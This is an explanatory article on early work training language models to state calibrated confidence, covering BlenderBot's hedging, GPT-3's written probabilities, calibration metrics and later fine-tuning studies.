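# Early demonstrations that fine-tuned language models can state calibrated confidence

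## What it means for a stated confidence to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a language model that states how likely each of its answers is to be correct. Language models often produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a calibrated probability next to each answer would give readers some idea of which ones to check.

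Three early studies trained language models to give a signal of this kind. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) made a chatbot hedge answers that it would probably get wrong. They released the first version of their paper, *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, in December 2020, and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published it in 2022. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, until it wrote a probability such as "61%" after its answers to arithmetic questions. They released their paper, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, on May 28, 2022. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would answer a question correctly.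 Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, came out in July 2022.

### The definition

The formal definition that Lin and colleagues use comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Take a model's answer to a question, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to that answer being correct. The model is perfectly calibrated if

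Pr(the answer is correct | p = x) = x, for every x from 0 to 1.

Stated confidence is calibrated if, among all answers given probability x, a fraction x are correct. For example, of 100 answers given a probability of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

Calibration is defined over groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong and neither outcome shows that a stated confidence of 80% was a bad number. It also depends on the set of questions, so the same model may be calibrated on easy questions and far off on hard ones. Lin and colleagues built their experiment around such a difference between training and test questions, which is usually called distribution shift.

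### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

One reason to train a language model to state a probability is that the probabilities it already produces are for strings of text, not for claims. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string, which is only one of many ways to make the same claim.

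Suppose a model, asked for the first president of the United States, outputs "George Washington" with probability 0.5, "Washington" with probability 0.3 and "It was George Washington" with probability 0.2. Every output makes the same true claim, so the answer is certain to be correct. But someone who took the probability of the most likely string, 0.5, as the model's confidence would conclude that the model was guessing. Lin and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty over tokens from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a claim is true. A person who says a vaccine is likely to work is expressing epistemic uncertainty about the vaccine, not uncertainty about how to word the sentence.

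One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases. Zhengbao Jiang and others did roughly this in 2021, according to Lin and colleagues. They generated paraphrases of each answer by translating it into another language and back, then summed the model's probability over the set. This improved calibration but required more computation. For a complex claim, however, the set of paraphrases is vast and has no clear boundary. The method also fails when a question has many different correct answers. Lin and colleagues, for example, asked for any prime number below 208, of which there are 46. A model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each correct answer only about 0.02.

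Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem for multiple-choice questions by labeling the options with letters, so that each possible answer was a single token such as "B". In this format, their largest models produced well-calibrated probabilities. Open questions have no list of options, so researchers need a probability that applies to the claim itself, and the three studies approach this differently. Lin and colleagues have the model write the probability as text, which they call verbalized probability. Kadavath and colleagues extract a number from the model, either for one proposed answer or for the question as a whole. Mielke and colleagues use linguistic confidence, the degree of doubt or certainty that an answer's wording conveys, as in "I'm not sure, but" or "Obviously". Such wording doesn't specify a number, so calibration here means more loosely that confidently worded answers should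 be right much more often than hedged ones.

### Three ways to score a stated probability

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. With n answers, stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and outcomes y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lin and colleagues call this quantity the mean squared error (MSE). Lower is better, and a model scores 0 only if it states 100% confidence in every correct answer and 0% in every wrong one. In their example, GPT-3 answers a question correctly and rates its confidence "Medium". The correct answer counts as 1 and "Medium" counts as 0.5, so the score is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

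The binned calibration error follows the definition of calibration more directly. It needs bins because real data rarely hold enough answers with exactly the same probability. Researchers sort the answers by stated probability, cut them into K groups, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers in it. In the version that Lin and colleagues use, every group holds the same number of answers, and

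binned error = (1/K) Σ |accuracy of group k − average confidence of group k|.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every stated probability would make a calibrated model underconfident without changing its AUROC.

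An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A system answers ten questions. It states 80% confidence in five answers, four of which are correct, and 20% confidence in the other five, two of which are correct.

For the Brier score, the four correct answers at 80% contribute 0.04 each and the wrong one contributes 0.64, for a sum of 0.80. The two correct answers at 20% contribute 0.64 each and the three wrong ones 0.04 each, for a sum of 1.40. The total of 2.20 over ten answers gives a score of 0.22. For the binned error, the 80% group has accuracy 0.8 and a gap of 0, while the 20% group has accuracy 0.4 and a gap of 0.2, so the average gap is 0.10. For AUROC, six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the scores tie in 10, and the incorrect answer has the higher score in 2. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (12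 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

If the system instead states 60% every time, it is perfectly calibrated on these questions, because six of the ten answers are correct. Its binned error is 0, and its Brier score is 0.24, a little worse than before. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied, so the stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are correct.

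| Stated probabilities for the same ten answers | Brier score | Binned error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for five, 20% for five | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |

The last row shows the first system with its 20% raised to 40% to match the group's accuracy. The order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, while both other scores improve. The corrected system beats the constant on the Brier score because it is calibrated and also distinguishes between answers. Lin and colleagues note that the Brier score combines calibration error with "sharpness", whereas the binned error measures calibration alone. If a paper reports only the binned error, readers therefore can't tell whether its model does more than repeat an average.

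### The score of a constant

The constant is worth working out in general, since it is the minimum that any trained confidence signal ought to beat. Suppose that a share a of the answers is correct and that the system states the same probability c for all of them. Each correct answer contributes (1 − c)² and each wrong one c², so the Brier score is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c² = a(1 − a) + (a − c)².

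The first term depends only on how accurate the answers are, so no choice of constant can remove it. The second is the penalty for choosing the wrong constant, and it is zero when c equals a. For the same reason, the Brier score rewards honest reporting. If an answer has probability a of being correct, the expected score is lowest when the stated probability is exactly a. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the binned error is not a proper scoring rule.

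Stating a confidence of 0.5 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the accuracy, which Kadavath and colleagues quote as the chance level for a binary task. Chance is often too easy a standard, though. If only 5% of a model's answers are correct, stating 5% for all of them gives an excellent-looking Brier score of about 0.05 without distinguishing the right answers from the wrong ones. Lin and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried models smaller than GPT-3, which were so poor at arithmetic that stating 0% every time would have achieved reasonable calibration, so the test was no longer a challenge.

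They therefore compared their trained model with a constant baseline, which assigns every answer the same probability, chosen to give the best Brier score on the training questions. By the formula, that probability is the accuracy on the training questions. If accuracy changes under distribution shift, the baseline scores worse than the best constant for the test questions. For example, if accuracy were 0.2 in training and 0.6 in testing, the baseline would score 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, while the best constant would score 0.24. The baseline's binned error would be 0.4, the change in accuracy. The baseline is therefore stronger, and beating it means more, when the training and test questions are about equally hard for the model.

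### Differences in binning

The three studies compute the binned error differently. Lin and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues both put equal numbers of answers in each bin. Lin and colleagues call the result the mean absolute deviation (MAD), while Kadavath and colleagues call it the expected calibration error (ECE) and always use ten bins. Mielke and colleagues also report an ECE, but they follow Guo and colleagues in dividing the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. They compare the accuracy in each bin with the bin's midpoint, whereas Guo and colleagues compare it with the average confidence of the answers in the bin.

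These choices change the calibration error. With twenty intervals and the midpoint rule, the first system in the table scores 0.125 if a value on a boundary goes to the lower interval and 0.10 if it goes to the upper one. The number of groups can matter far more. With ten groups of one answer each, the same system would score 0.38, because a single answer has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, so the gap is large even when the probability is good. Very wide groups make the score too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. I would not read much into small differences in calibration error between papers.

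### What earlier work had established

Most work on calibration before these studies dealt with classifiers, networks that choose one label from a fixed list. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer image classifier of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on the same photographs. The older design's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that this happens because a large network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling, the correction that worked best on most of their datasets, rescales the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out examples. It assumes that those examples come from the same distribution as the test questions,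 an assumption that Lin and colleagues designed their tests to violate.

Evidence on the calibration of language models was mixed. Mielke and colleagues cite work that found two pre-trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, well calibrated on tasks similar to those in their training data. They also cite the study by Jiang and others, which found the text generator T5 poorly calibrated on question answering. Another finding they cite is that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, was right on 63.1% of the 1% of questions where it was most confident. This is evidence that the model's scores rank answers usefully, but judging its calibration would also require the probabilities it gave to those answers.

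Other researchers trained models to abstain. In 2020, Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang trained a second model, a "calibrator", to predict whether a question-answering model would be correct. If the calibrator predicted an error, the system could decline to answer. Mielke and colleagues also used a calibrator, but they wanted the chatbot to answer anyway, in less misleading words.

The closest forerunner of a stated probability came from prompting, without any training. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen prompted GPT-3 to express its uncertainty on simple trivia questions. One of his prompts had the model put a rating such as "remote" or "highly likely" before each answer. His companion page on the model's creative writing, *GPT 3*, advises users who want the model to detect gibberish to tell it in the prompt not to answer nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a similar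 prompt that Nick Cammarata of OpenAI tried. It told the model to answer normal questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsensical ones, and included two examples of nonsense.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 a few questions with a prompt that also allowed the reply "I don't know". GPT-3 gave that reply to five quite easy questions and called three meaningful ones nonsense. When it answered, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged that, on this very small sample, it told the categories apart better than chance. Seven answers are far too few to check any probability against a frequency.

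Lin and colleagues credit Branwen and claim that, to their knowledge, they are the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. The claim seems fair for written probabilities but needs a qualification for natural language in general. About seventeen months earlier, Mielke and colleagues had adjusted a chatbot's wording to match its chance of being right, and Lin and colleagues do not cite them.

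## A dialogue agent trained to hedge answers it would probably get wrong

Mielke and colleagues worked with BlenderBot, an open-source chatbot that Facebook AI (now Meta AI) built for casual conversation. In tests published when the company announced BlenderBot, 75% of evaluators said they would rather have a long conversation with it than with Meena, a rival chatbot from Google. But BlenderBot was a poor source of facts. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, it chose the feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material."

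Mielke and colleagues used the version with 2.7 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge quiz questions. The model had no documents to consult, so it could draw only on what it had retained from training. Human judges rated 4.8% of its answers correct, but 28% sounded confident to them (29% according to an automatic classifier). Only about 14% of the confident answers were correct.

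The larger BlenderBot, with 9.4 billion parameters, had the same problem. Scored automatically, it answered 8.5% of the questions correctly, against 5.0% for the smaller model, but the classifier labeled both as confident on 29% to 30% of questions. The text generation settings mattered more. By default, BlenderBot had to write at least 20 tokens, which rules out a bare "I don't know". When Mielke and colleagues removed this minimum and a block on repeated phrases, the smaller model sounded confident 75% of the time, while its accuracy rose only to 6.4%. Some of the default model's hedging was therefore probably padding. They kept the default settings because they wanted to improve the version people were most likely to use, which evaluators had rated the most engaging.

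### Labels for wording and correctness

Annotators gave each answer one label for wording and one for correctness. The wording label was DK for an admission of not knowing, LO for an answer that expressed doubt, and HI for one that sounded confident. Replies that didn't address the question got the label OT, for off-topic.

The correctness label had four levels: absurd or missing, wrong, right but with a false addition, and right. Mielke and colleagues merged the first two into "incorrect" and the last two into "correct", which makes "correct" fairly generous. For example, when asked which city The White Stripes and Kid Rock come from, BlenderBot placed the band in Jacksonville, Florida, and Kid Rock in Detroit, and the answer counted as correct.

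Three people labeled each of 5,000 test answers. In the validation data, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct 94% of the time, but on how much confidence it expressed only 44% of the time. The labels DK (admits not knowing) and LO (expresses uncertainty) were especially hard to separate, since a reply like "I don't know, but I know that..." fits both. Mielke and colleagues kept the 4,793 test answers that had a majority label.

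Training required many more labels than people could supply, so the researchers automated the judgments of both correctness and wording. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers in TriviaQA's list. Compared with the human labels, 85% of the answers this rule marked correct were correct (its precision), and it found 91% of all the correct answers (its recall). Some errors came from gaps in the list. For a question about the tool used to sharpen a knife, the list contained only variants of "steel", so the rule would mark "whetstone" wrong. To judge how confidently answers were worded, the researchers trained a classifier based on BERT, a smaller language model, on 2,000 labeled answers. It separated HI from the other labels well but often confused DK with LO.

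### How the system chooses and writes a hedge

In the finished system, a calibrator predicts whether BlenderBot's answer is correct, and a fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot rewrites the answer to express the right amount of doubt.

The calibrator is a small neural network that outputs a probability that BlenderBot's answer is correct. Its input is BlenderBot's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes the question and generates the answer. Its input never includes the accepted answers. Mielke and colleagues trained it on BlenderBot's own answers to 50,000 TriviaQA questions and the automatic grades for those answers.

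Mielke and colleagues trained the rewriting model in two stages. In the first, they attached a control token to each of 25,000 TriviaQA training questions. A control token is an artificial word that specifies what kind of output the model should produce. Each token (DK, LO or HI) matched the wording of BlenderBot's original answer, which the model was trained to reproduce. They discarded all the wrong answers, and because BlenderBot's accuracy was near 5%, probably little more than a thousand different examples remained. They then repeated examples to restore the original mix of wordings.

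After this stage, changing the token changed the wording and often the answer too. Hedging a different answer is of little use, because the calibrator's prediction was about the original one. The second stage therefore added BlenderBot's original answer to the input, along with another control token for whether the new answer should have the same content. The model learned from pairs of answers, one from BlenderBot and one from the stage-one model. Pairs in which both answers were correct served as examples of the same content, and pairs in which only one was correct served as examples of different content. At test time, the system always uses the same-content token.

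The second stage made the model much better at preserving BlenderBot's correct answers. When Mielke and colleagues forced the final model to use HI wording, it still correctly answered 88.46% of the questions that BlenderBot had got right. The stage-one model correctly answered only 56.81% of them.

The researchers dropped every pair in which both answers were wrong, because there are so many ways to be wrong. The model therefore had no training examples that kept a wrong answer but changed its tone. When asked what a frogmouth is (it is a bird), BlenderBot said it was a kind of amphisbaenian, a legless reptile, that lives in fresh water. The finished system added a suitable hedge but also gave a different wrong answer: "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish."

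The model followed the control tokens reliably. People judged about 99% of its answers under DK or LO as not confident, and 96% of those under HI as confident. In the paper's two randomly chosen examples, DK and LO produced identical sentences.

The last step was to decide which predicted probabilities should get which wording. Mielke and colleagues tried cut-offs in steps of 0.025 on 1,000 of the test questions, which they then excluded from the final results, and chose those that gave the highest share of correct answers among the confident ones. With these cut-offs, the system requests HI above a predicted probability of 0.375 and LO below it. The cut-off between DK and LO was 0, so the system never requests DK, although annotators still gave that label to 12% of its answers.

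A threshold of 0.375 is low for confident wording. Even with a perfect calibrator, the agent would not hedge an answer that had a 40% chance of being right.

### What happened to the confident answers

Mielke and colleagues report that, on the remaining 3,793 test answers, the share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9% (p < 10⁻⁶). Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, which was not statistically significant.

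The paper lists the number of answers with each wording and the percentage that were correct. Multiplying the two gives the counts of correct answers below, which are not in the paper.

| Wording, as judged by people | BlenderBot: answers | BlenderBot: correct | Hedging system: answers | Hedging system: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (HI) | 1,062 | 146 | 72 | 28 |
| Doubtful (LO) | 1,442 | 33 | 3,258 | 156 |
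| Admits not knowing (DK) | 1,198 | 4 | 456 | 9 |
| Ignores the question (OT) | 91 | not scored | 7 | not scored |
| Total | 3,793 | 183 | 3,793 | 193 |

The improvement came with a 93% drop in the number of confident answers. Confident errors fell from 916 to 44, as intended, but confident correct answers also fell, from 146 to 28, and the system hedged 165 of its 193 correct answers. Mielke and colleagues call the drop in confident answers a necessary side effect for a chatbot that is usually wrong. That is reasonable for the errors, but it doesn't explain why the system hedged so many correct answers. It did so partly because the rule for choosing the threshold rewarded a high success rate among confident answers and did not penalize hedging a correct one.

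The new rate of 38.9% is also based on only 72 answers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 50%, which is still entirely above the original model's interval of about 12% to 16%.

The counts also show that BlenderBot's original wording was more informative than the figure of 14% suggests. Its confident answers were right 13.7% of the time and its other replies 1.4% of the time, a ratio of about ten to one. For the hedging system, the rates are 38.9% and 4.4%, or about nine to one. If we score wording as either confident or not, the AUROC is about 0.77 for the original model and 0.57 for the hedging system. By this measure, the hedging system's wording is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it hedges nearly all its right answers. Its calibration is better in the looser sense that applies to wording, since a reader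 has more reason to trust a confident answer than before, though that answer is still more likely wrong than right.

A much simpler system would have achieved some of this. Mielke and colleagues tested the rewriting model with LO requested for every answer, which requires no calibrator. People still judged 0.7% of its answers as confident, and 22.2% of those were correct, which corresponds to 6 out of 27. The calibrator therefore added 45 confident answers compared with always hedging, and 22 of those were correct. The paper reports that 22.2% and 38.9% also differ at p < 10⁻⁶, which is hard to reconcile with counts this small. An ordinary test that treats 6 out of 27 and 28 out of 72 as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.12.

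Requesting HI every time unexpectedly raised overall accuracy to 7.7%, significantly above the original 4.8%. One likely reason is that hedging lets the model avoid giving an answer that could be right. Asked how many Von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, BlenderBot replied that it wasn't sure but did know that the film was based on a novel by James Fenimore Cooper. Under HI, it answered the question but got the number wrong, saying there were eight children, "including Sally Hemings, Sally Field, and Johnny Depp," when there were seven.

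### How much the calibrator could predict

The calibrator's binned calibration error was low, at 0.018, but stating 4.8% for every answer would do nearly as well, scoring about 0.023 under the paper's midpoint rule.

Log loss is a better test here. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the calibrator assigned to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better. A constant prediction equal to the base rate a has an expected log loss of

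−a ln(a) − (1 − a) ln(1 − a),

which is about 0.193 for a = 0.048. The trained calibrator scored 0.165, about 14% lower. So it did more than repeat the average, but the gain is modest.

Mielke and colleagues also trained calibrators on less information. The question-only version used the hidden states from the part of BlenderBot that reads the question. Another version used only the states from the part that writes the answer. For a third, they fine-tuned a separate BERT model to predict correctness from the words, without BlenderBot's hidden states. The last row of the table is the constant worked out above.

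| Input to the calibrator | Log loss | Binned calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for question and answer | 0.165 | 0.018 |
| Hidden states for the answer only | 0.163 | 0.015 |
| Hidden states for the question only | 0.180 | 0.006 |
| Separate BERT model | 0.164 | 0.016 |
| None (4.8% for every answer) | 0.193 | 0.023 |

Leaving out the question's hidden states did not hurt performance. This isn't surprising, because BlenderBot attends to the question while generating its answer, so the answer's hidden states carry information about both.

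Mielke and colleagues conclude that questions alone contain enough information to predict correctness almost as reliably as the full calibrator does. The calibration error supports this, since the question-only version has the best score in the table. The conclusion is too generous on log loss, where the question-only version improved on the constant by about 0.013, less than half of the full calibrator's 0.028. The question is evidently quite useful for predicting whether BlenderBot will succeed, but the answer adds more information.

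Mielke and colleagues looked at the answers that the calibrator rated most highly, saw no obvious surface pattern, and took this as support for the view that it uses richer information inside the chatbot. The BERT result weakens that argument, because BERT predicted BlenderBot's errors as well as the full calibrator did without access to BlenderBot's internal states. It could do this by learning which kinds of questions BlenderBot tends to get wrong. A simpler analysis in the same paper found that questions starting with "Who" or "Which" were especially likely to get a wrong answer. Mielke and colleagues do add that BERT's performance seems less robust. Kadavath and colleagues later tested the issue more directly, with two different models.

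The calibrator gave only 28 answers in the test set a probability above 0.5. These are not the same 28 as the confident correct answers above. The highest probability was 0.782, for the answer that the pancreas produces insulin. The average for the group was 0.61, and 14 of the 28 answers (50%) were right. With so few answers, the difference between the average probability and the share correct could easily be chance.

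### Moving the hedge into the model

In this system, a separate component decides whether to hedge. The rewriting model can produce either tone but wasn't trained to judge which one an answer deserves. Mielke and colleagues present this as partly an advantage, since an operator can change the policy without retraining anything. For example, a chatbot could admit ignorance freely in sensitive settings but make confident mistakes in casual conversation, where they might be funny. For cases that don't need this flexibility, they suggest "baking in" the calibration so that the model directly writes with the right level of confidence, but they leave that to future work.

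Mielke and colleagues also trained and tested the calibrator on questions from the same dataset, so its predictions might fail on other subjects or in ordinary conversation, where a reply often contains several claims or none. The fine-tuning did little damage to BlenderBot's conversational ability. Its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by less than one point on its original training tasks. The researchers warn that better calibration doesn't make such models fit for most uses beyond entertainment and research, because it doesn't improve their low accuracy.

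Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to add expressions of certainty or uncertainty based on the probability it gave to the correct answer. The model had only a limited ability to use these expressions in a calibrated way. It was also less accurate when the hedge came before the answer (63%) than otherwise (80%). A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a hedge that comes first becomes part of the context for the answer.

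Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur had more success with Google's Gemini 1.0 models in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), which they presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They used two sizes of model, Small and Medium, each in a pre-trained version and a version further trained to follow instructions. They measured each model's confidence in its own answers, translated it into words, and trained the same model to write those words.

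The model generated four answers to each question and was then asked whether each answer was true or false. Its confidence in an answer was the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). Chaudhry and colleagues corrected these scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. The correction can therefore move scores closer to the observed frequencies of correct answers without reversing the order of any two answers. They fitted it on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA.

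The researchers then converted each score into a phrase, using a table based on a survey of how people interpret probability words. For example, scores from 0.87 to 0.99 became "almost certain" or "highly likely", those from 0.40 to 0.62 became "chances are about even", and those from 0.18 to 0.39 became "I doubt" or "unlikely". They capped the number of training examples in each range so that no single level of confidence would dominate. This left between 7,590 and 12,556 examples per model for TriviaQA and between 3,969 and 8,935 for AmbigQA. Wrong answers stayed in the training data with the phrases assigned to their scores, and removing them made no significant difference.

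The resulting model needs no calibrator when it answers a question, because the self-rating, the correction and the table of phrases are used only to build the training data. To test the models, Chaudhry and colleagues converted each phrase back into the average of its range and compared it with accuracy on 7,993 TriviaQA questions and 898 AmbigQA questions held out of training. They report good calibration for both model sizes, with and without instruction training. Their charts plot accuracy separately for each range of confidence, so readers could spot a model that had only learned to attach the same average phrase to every answer.

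Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer, and worse when it came before the answer or was worked into the sentence. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that putting the phrase last is easier because it can't influence an answer the model has already written, and they cite results from Zhou and colleagues in support. Designers of conversational systems therefore have to choose between better calibration and the order people often use, with the hedge first, as in BlenderBot's "I'm not sure, but".

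The method depends on how well the model rates its own answers. Chaudhry and colleagues had also planned to use TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, but they left it out of the fine-tuning because the Gemini models' self-ratings on it were poorly calibrated and the correction didn't help enough. A model trained on its own confidence will presumably reproduce any misplaced confidence. The researchers tested each fine-tuned model on questions from the same dataset as its training examples, so their results don't show how well calibrated the phrases would be on other datasets.

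Turning phrases into numbers is also difficult because two readers may understand "likely" differently, and the same reader may understand it differently in another context. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2025) therefore represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single score, and applies this to radiologists as well as language models. Chaudhry and colleagues use a single number per range, which is convenient for scoring but hides this variation.

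This kind of training is still useful for newer models. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested many language models, datasets and prompts, and found that the models mostly failed to express their internal uncertainty faithfully in words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) aims to fine-tune models to hedge without a special prompt. It measures a model's confidence by semantic uncertainty, or how much the model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. The method sorts these scores into five levels, has a stronger model such as GPT-5 write answers with matching degrees of doubt, and fine-tunes the original model on those answers.

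## How GPT-3 was trained to state a probability after its answer

Mielke and colleagues suggested training a chatbot to choose the right level of confidence without a separate calibrator, but left this to future work. Lin and colleagues did something similar with the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, training it to state its confidence as a number.

The researchers chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths differ from people's. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on questions like 2 × 3 × 7. Most adults would be sure of their answer to that, so a model that had only learned to copy human confidence would be badly overconfident. Arithmetic is also convenient because a program can write any number of questions and check the answers.

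### The questions

Lin and colleagues' test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders. They divided most tasks into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format (1000 or 1,000, for example), because both predictably affect how hard a question is for GPT-3. The totals below are sums from the paper's list of sub-tasks.

| Group | Use | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example |
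|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Training | 7 | 109 | What is 10 more than 23,298? |
| Multiply-divide | Testing | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? |
| Multi-answer | Testing | 6 | 16 | Name any perfect square smaller than 100 |

Both test groups involve concepts that are missing from the training questions. GPT-3 does even worse on Multiply-divide than on Add-subtract, the training group. It does much better on Multi-answer, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on Add-subtract, because each question has many correct answers. To be calibrated on Multi-answer, the model therefore has to state much higher probabilities than it usually saw in training.

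### One label for every answer in a sub-task

Lin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each training sub-task and recorded GPT-3's answers. They gave the model no worked examples and used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. They kept these answers fixed, so fine-tuning could change the stated confidence but not the accuracy.

Lin and colleagues then gave every answer in a sub-task the same target confidence, which was GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task, rounded down to a whole percentage. This produced about 10,000 examples across 109 sub-tasks.

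One example in the paper asks for 57368 rounded to the nearest 100. GPT-3 answered 57,400, which is correct, but the label is 19% because GPT-3 was usually wrong on that sub-task. A model that learned this label perfectly would get a Brier score of (1 − 0.19)² = 0.66 on the question, much worse than the 0.25 it would get for stating 50%.

The label scores better over the whole sub-task. If 19 of the 100 answers are correct, each correct answer contributes 0.66 and each wrong one contributes 0.19², or about 0.04, for an average of about 0.15. By the formula for the best constant, a model that reproduces the label exactly on a sub-task with accuracy p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This is 0 where GPT-3 always fails and reaches its maximum of 0.25 where GPT-3 is right half the time. Many of the training sub-tasks had accuracies close to 0, so the labels' expected score on them is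 also close to 0.

Suppose GPT-3 gets half the questions in a sub-task right, and some feature of the questions and answers divides them into two equal groups, one with 90% accuracy and one with 10%. The label is 50% for all of them, and a model that states 50% each time has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A model that used the feature to state 90% or 10% would score 0.09, but the labels would not teach it to do so. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example "10 × 10 = 100", which might get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3.

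Labeling each right answer 100% and each wrong one 0% would not have been a simple fix. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to give each possible next token a probability that matches how often it appears in similar training examples. If 19% of similar answers were labeled "100%" and the rest "0%", the model should give "100%" a probability of about 0.19, so under greedy decoding it would write "0%" every time. Averaged labels avoid this because they train the model to write the probability itself, in this case "19%".

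The averages are somewhat noisy. With 100 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 19% is about 4 percentage points. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the model writes a percentage such as 96% only if that exact number appeared in its training labels.

### Stopping before the model fits its labels

The difference between each answer's label and its outcome also affected how long to train. Lin and colleagues give the example of two questions from the same sub-task, one of which GPT-3 answers correctly. The label for both is 50%. A model that states 100% for the correct answer and 0% for the wrong one has a perfect Brier score but fits the labels poorly. Further training would push both numbers toward 50%, improving the fit but worsening the Brier score to 0.25.

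During training, the fit to the labels kept improving after the Brier score on the training answers had flattened or begun to rise. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped at around 2,700 examples, about a quarter of the set. They chose this stopping point using only the training questions. Their calibration curves for the test groups show no improvement with longer training.

If the Brier score rose with further training, that would suggest that the partly trained model could distinguish between answers within a sub-task and then lost some of this ability. A flat score would be less informative, because a model that had learned only the sub-task averages would also stop improving. In either case, the outcomes of individual answers were not used as training labels, but they influenced the final model by determining when training stopped.

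### Confidence in words, or in names

In a second version, the model wrote one of five words instead of a number. Lin and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals, one per word, and scored each word as the midpoint of its interval. This loses little precision, because if a sub-task's accuracy is within 0.1 of the midpoint, using the midpoint adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

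Lin and colleagues used the arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" throughout as GPT-3's confidence labels, because in their tests these worked very slightly better than the obvious words, "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". They report this only in an appendix. The paper's opening illustration instead shows GPT-3 giving its confidence as "Medium", and the abstract gives "high confidence" as an example of what the model writes.

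The names weaken the claim that the model expresses uncertainty "in words". A reader who saw "dan" after an answer would need the researchers' key to know how confident the model was. In this version the model is a five-way classifier whose classes are strings of text. The claim holds better for the numerical version, since "61%" means the same to readers as it does in the scoring. Chaudhry and colleagues' later Gemini models, which wrote phrases like "highly likely", are closer to what the abstract describes.

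GPT-3's pretraining text included many examples of people calling things likely or unlikely, but presumably none that used "sam" as a level of confidence. To perform as it did with the names, GPT-3 must therefore have learned from the fine-tuning examples which kinds of questions and answers went with each name, rather than copying how people use confidence words.

### The two signals used for comparison

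Lin and colleagues compared the written confidence with two numbers derived from GPT-3's token probabilities. The first, the answer logit, is the normalized log-probability of the model's own answer. For example, if GPT-3 answers 897 when asked for 952 − 55, the answer logit measures the probability GPT-3 assigned to the string "897". The answer logit requires no training, but it has the problems of string probabilities described earlier.

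The indirect logit measures how likely the model considers its answer to be correct. The researchers add the text "True/false:" after the question and answer, then take the log-probability of "True" as the next token. The model assigns a probability to a single statement, even when the question has many correct answers. This method resembles P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues studied soon afterwards.

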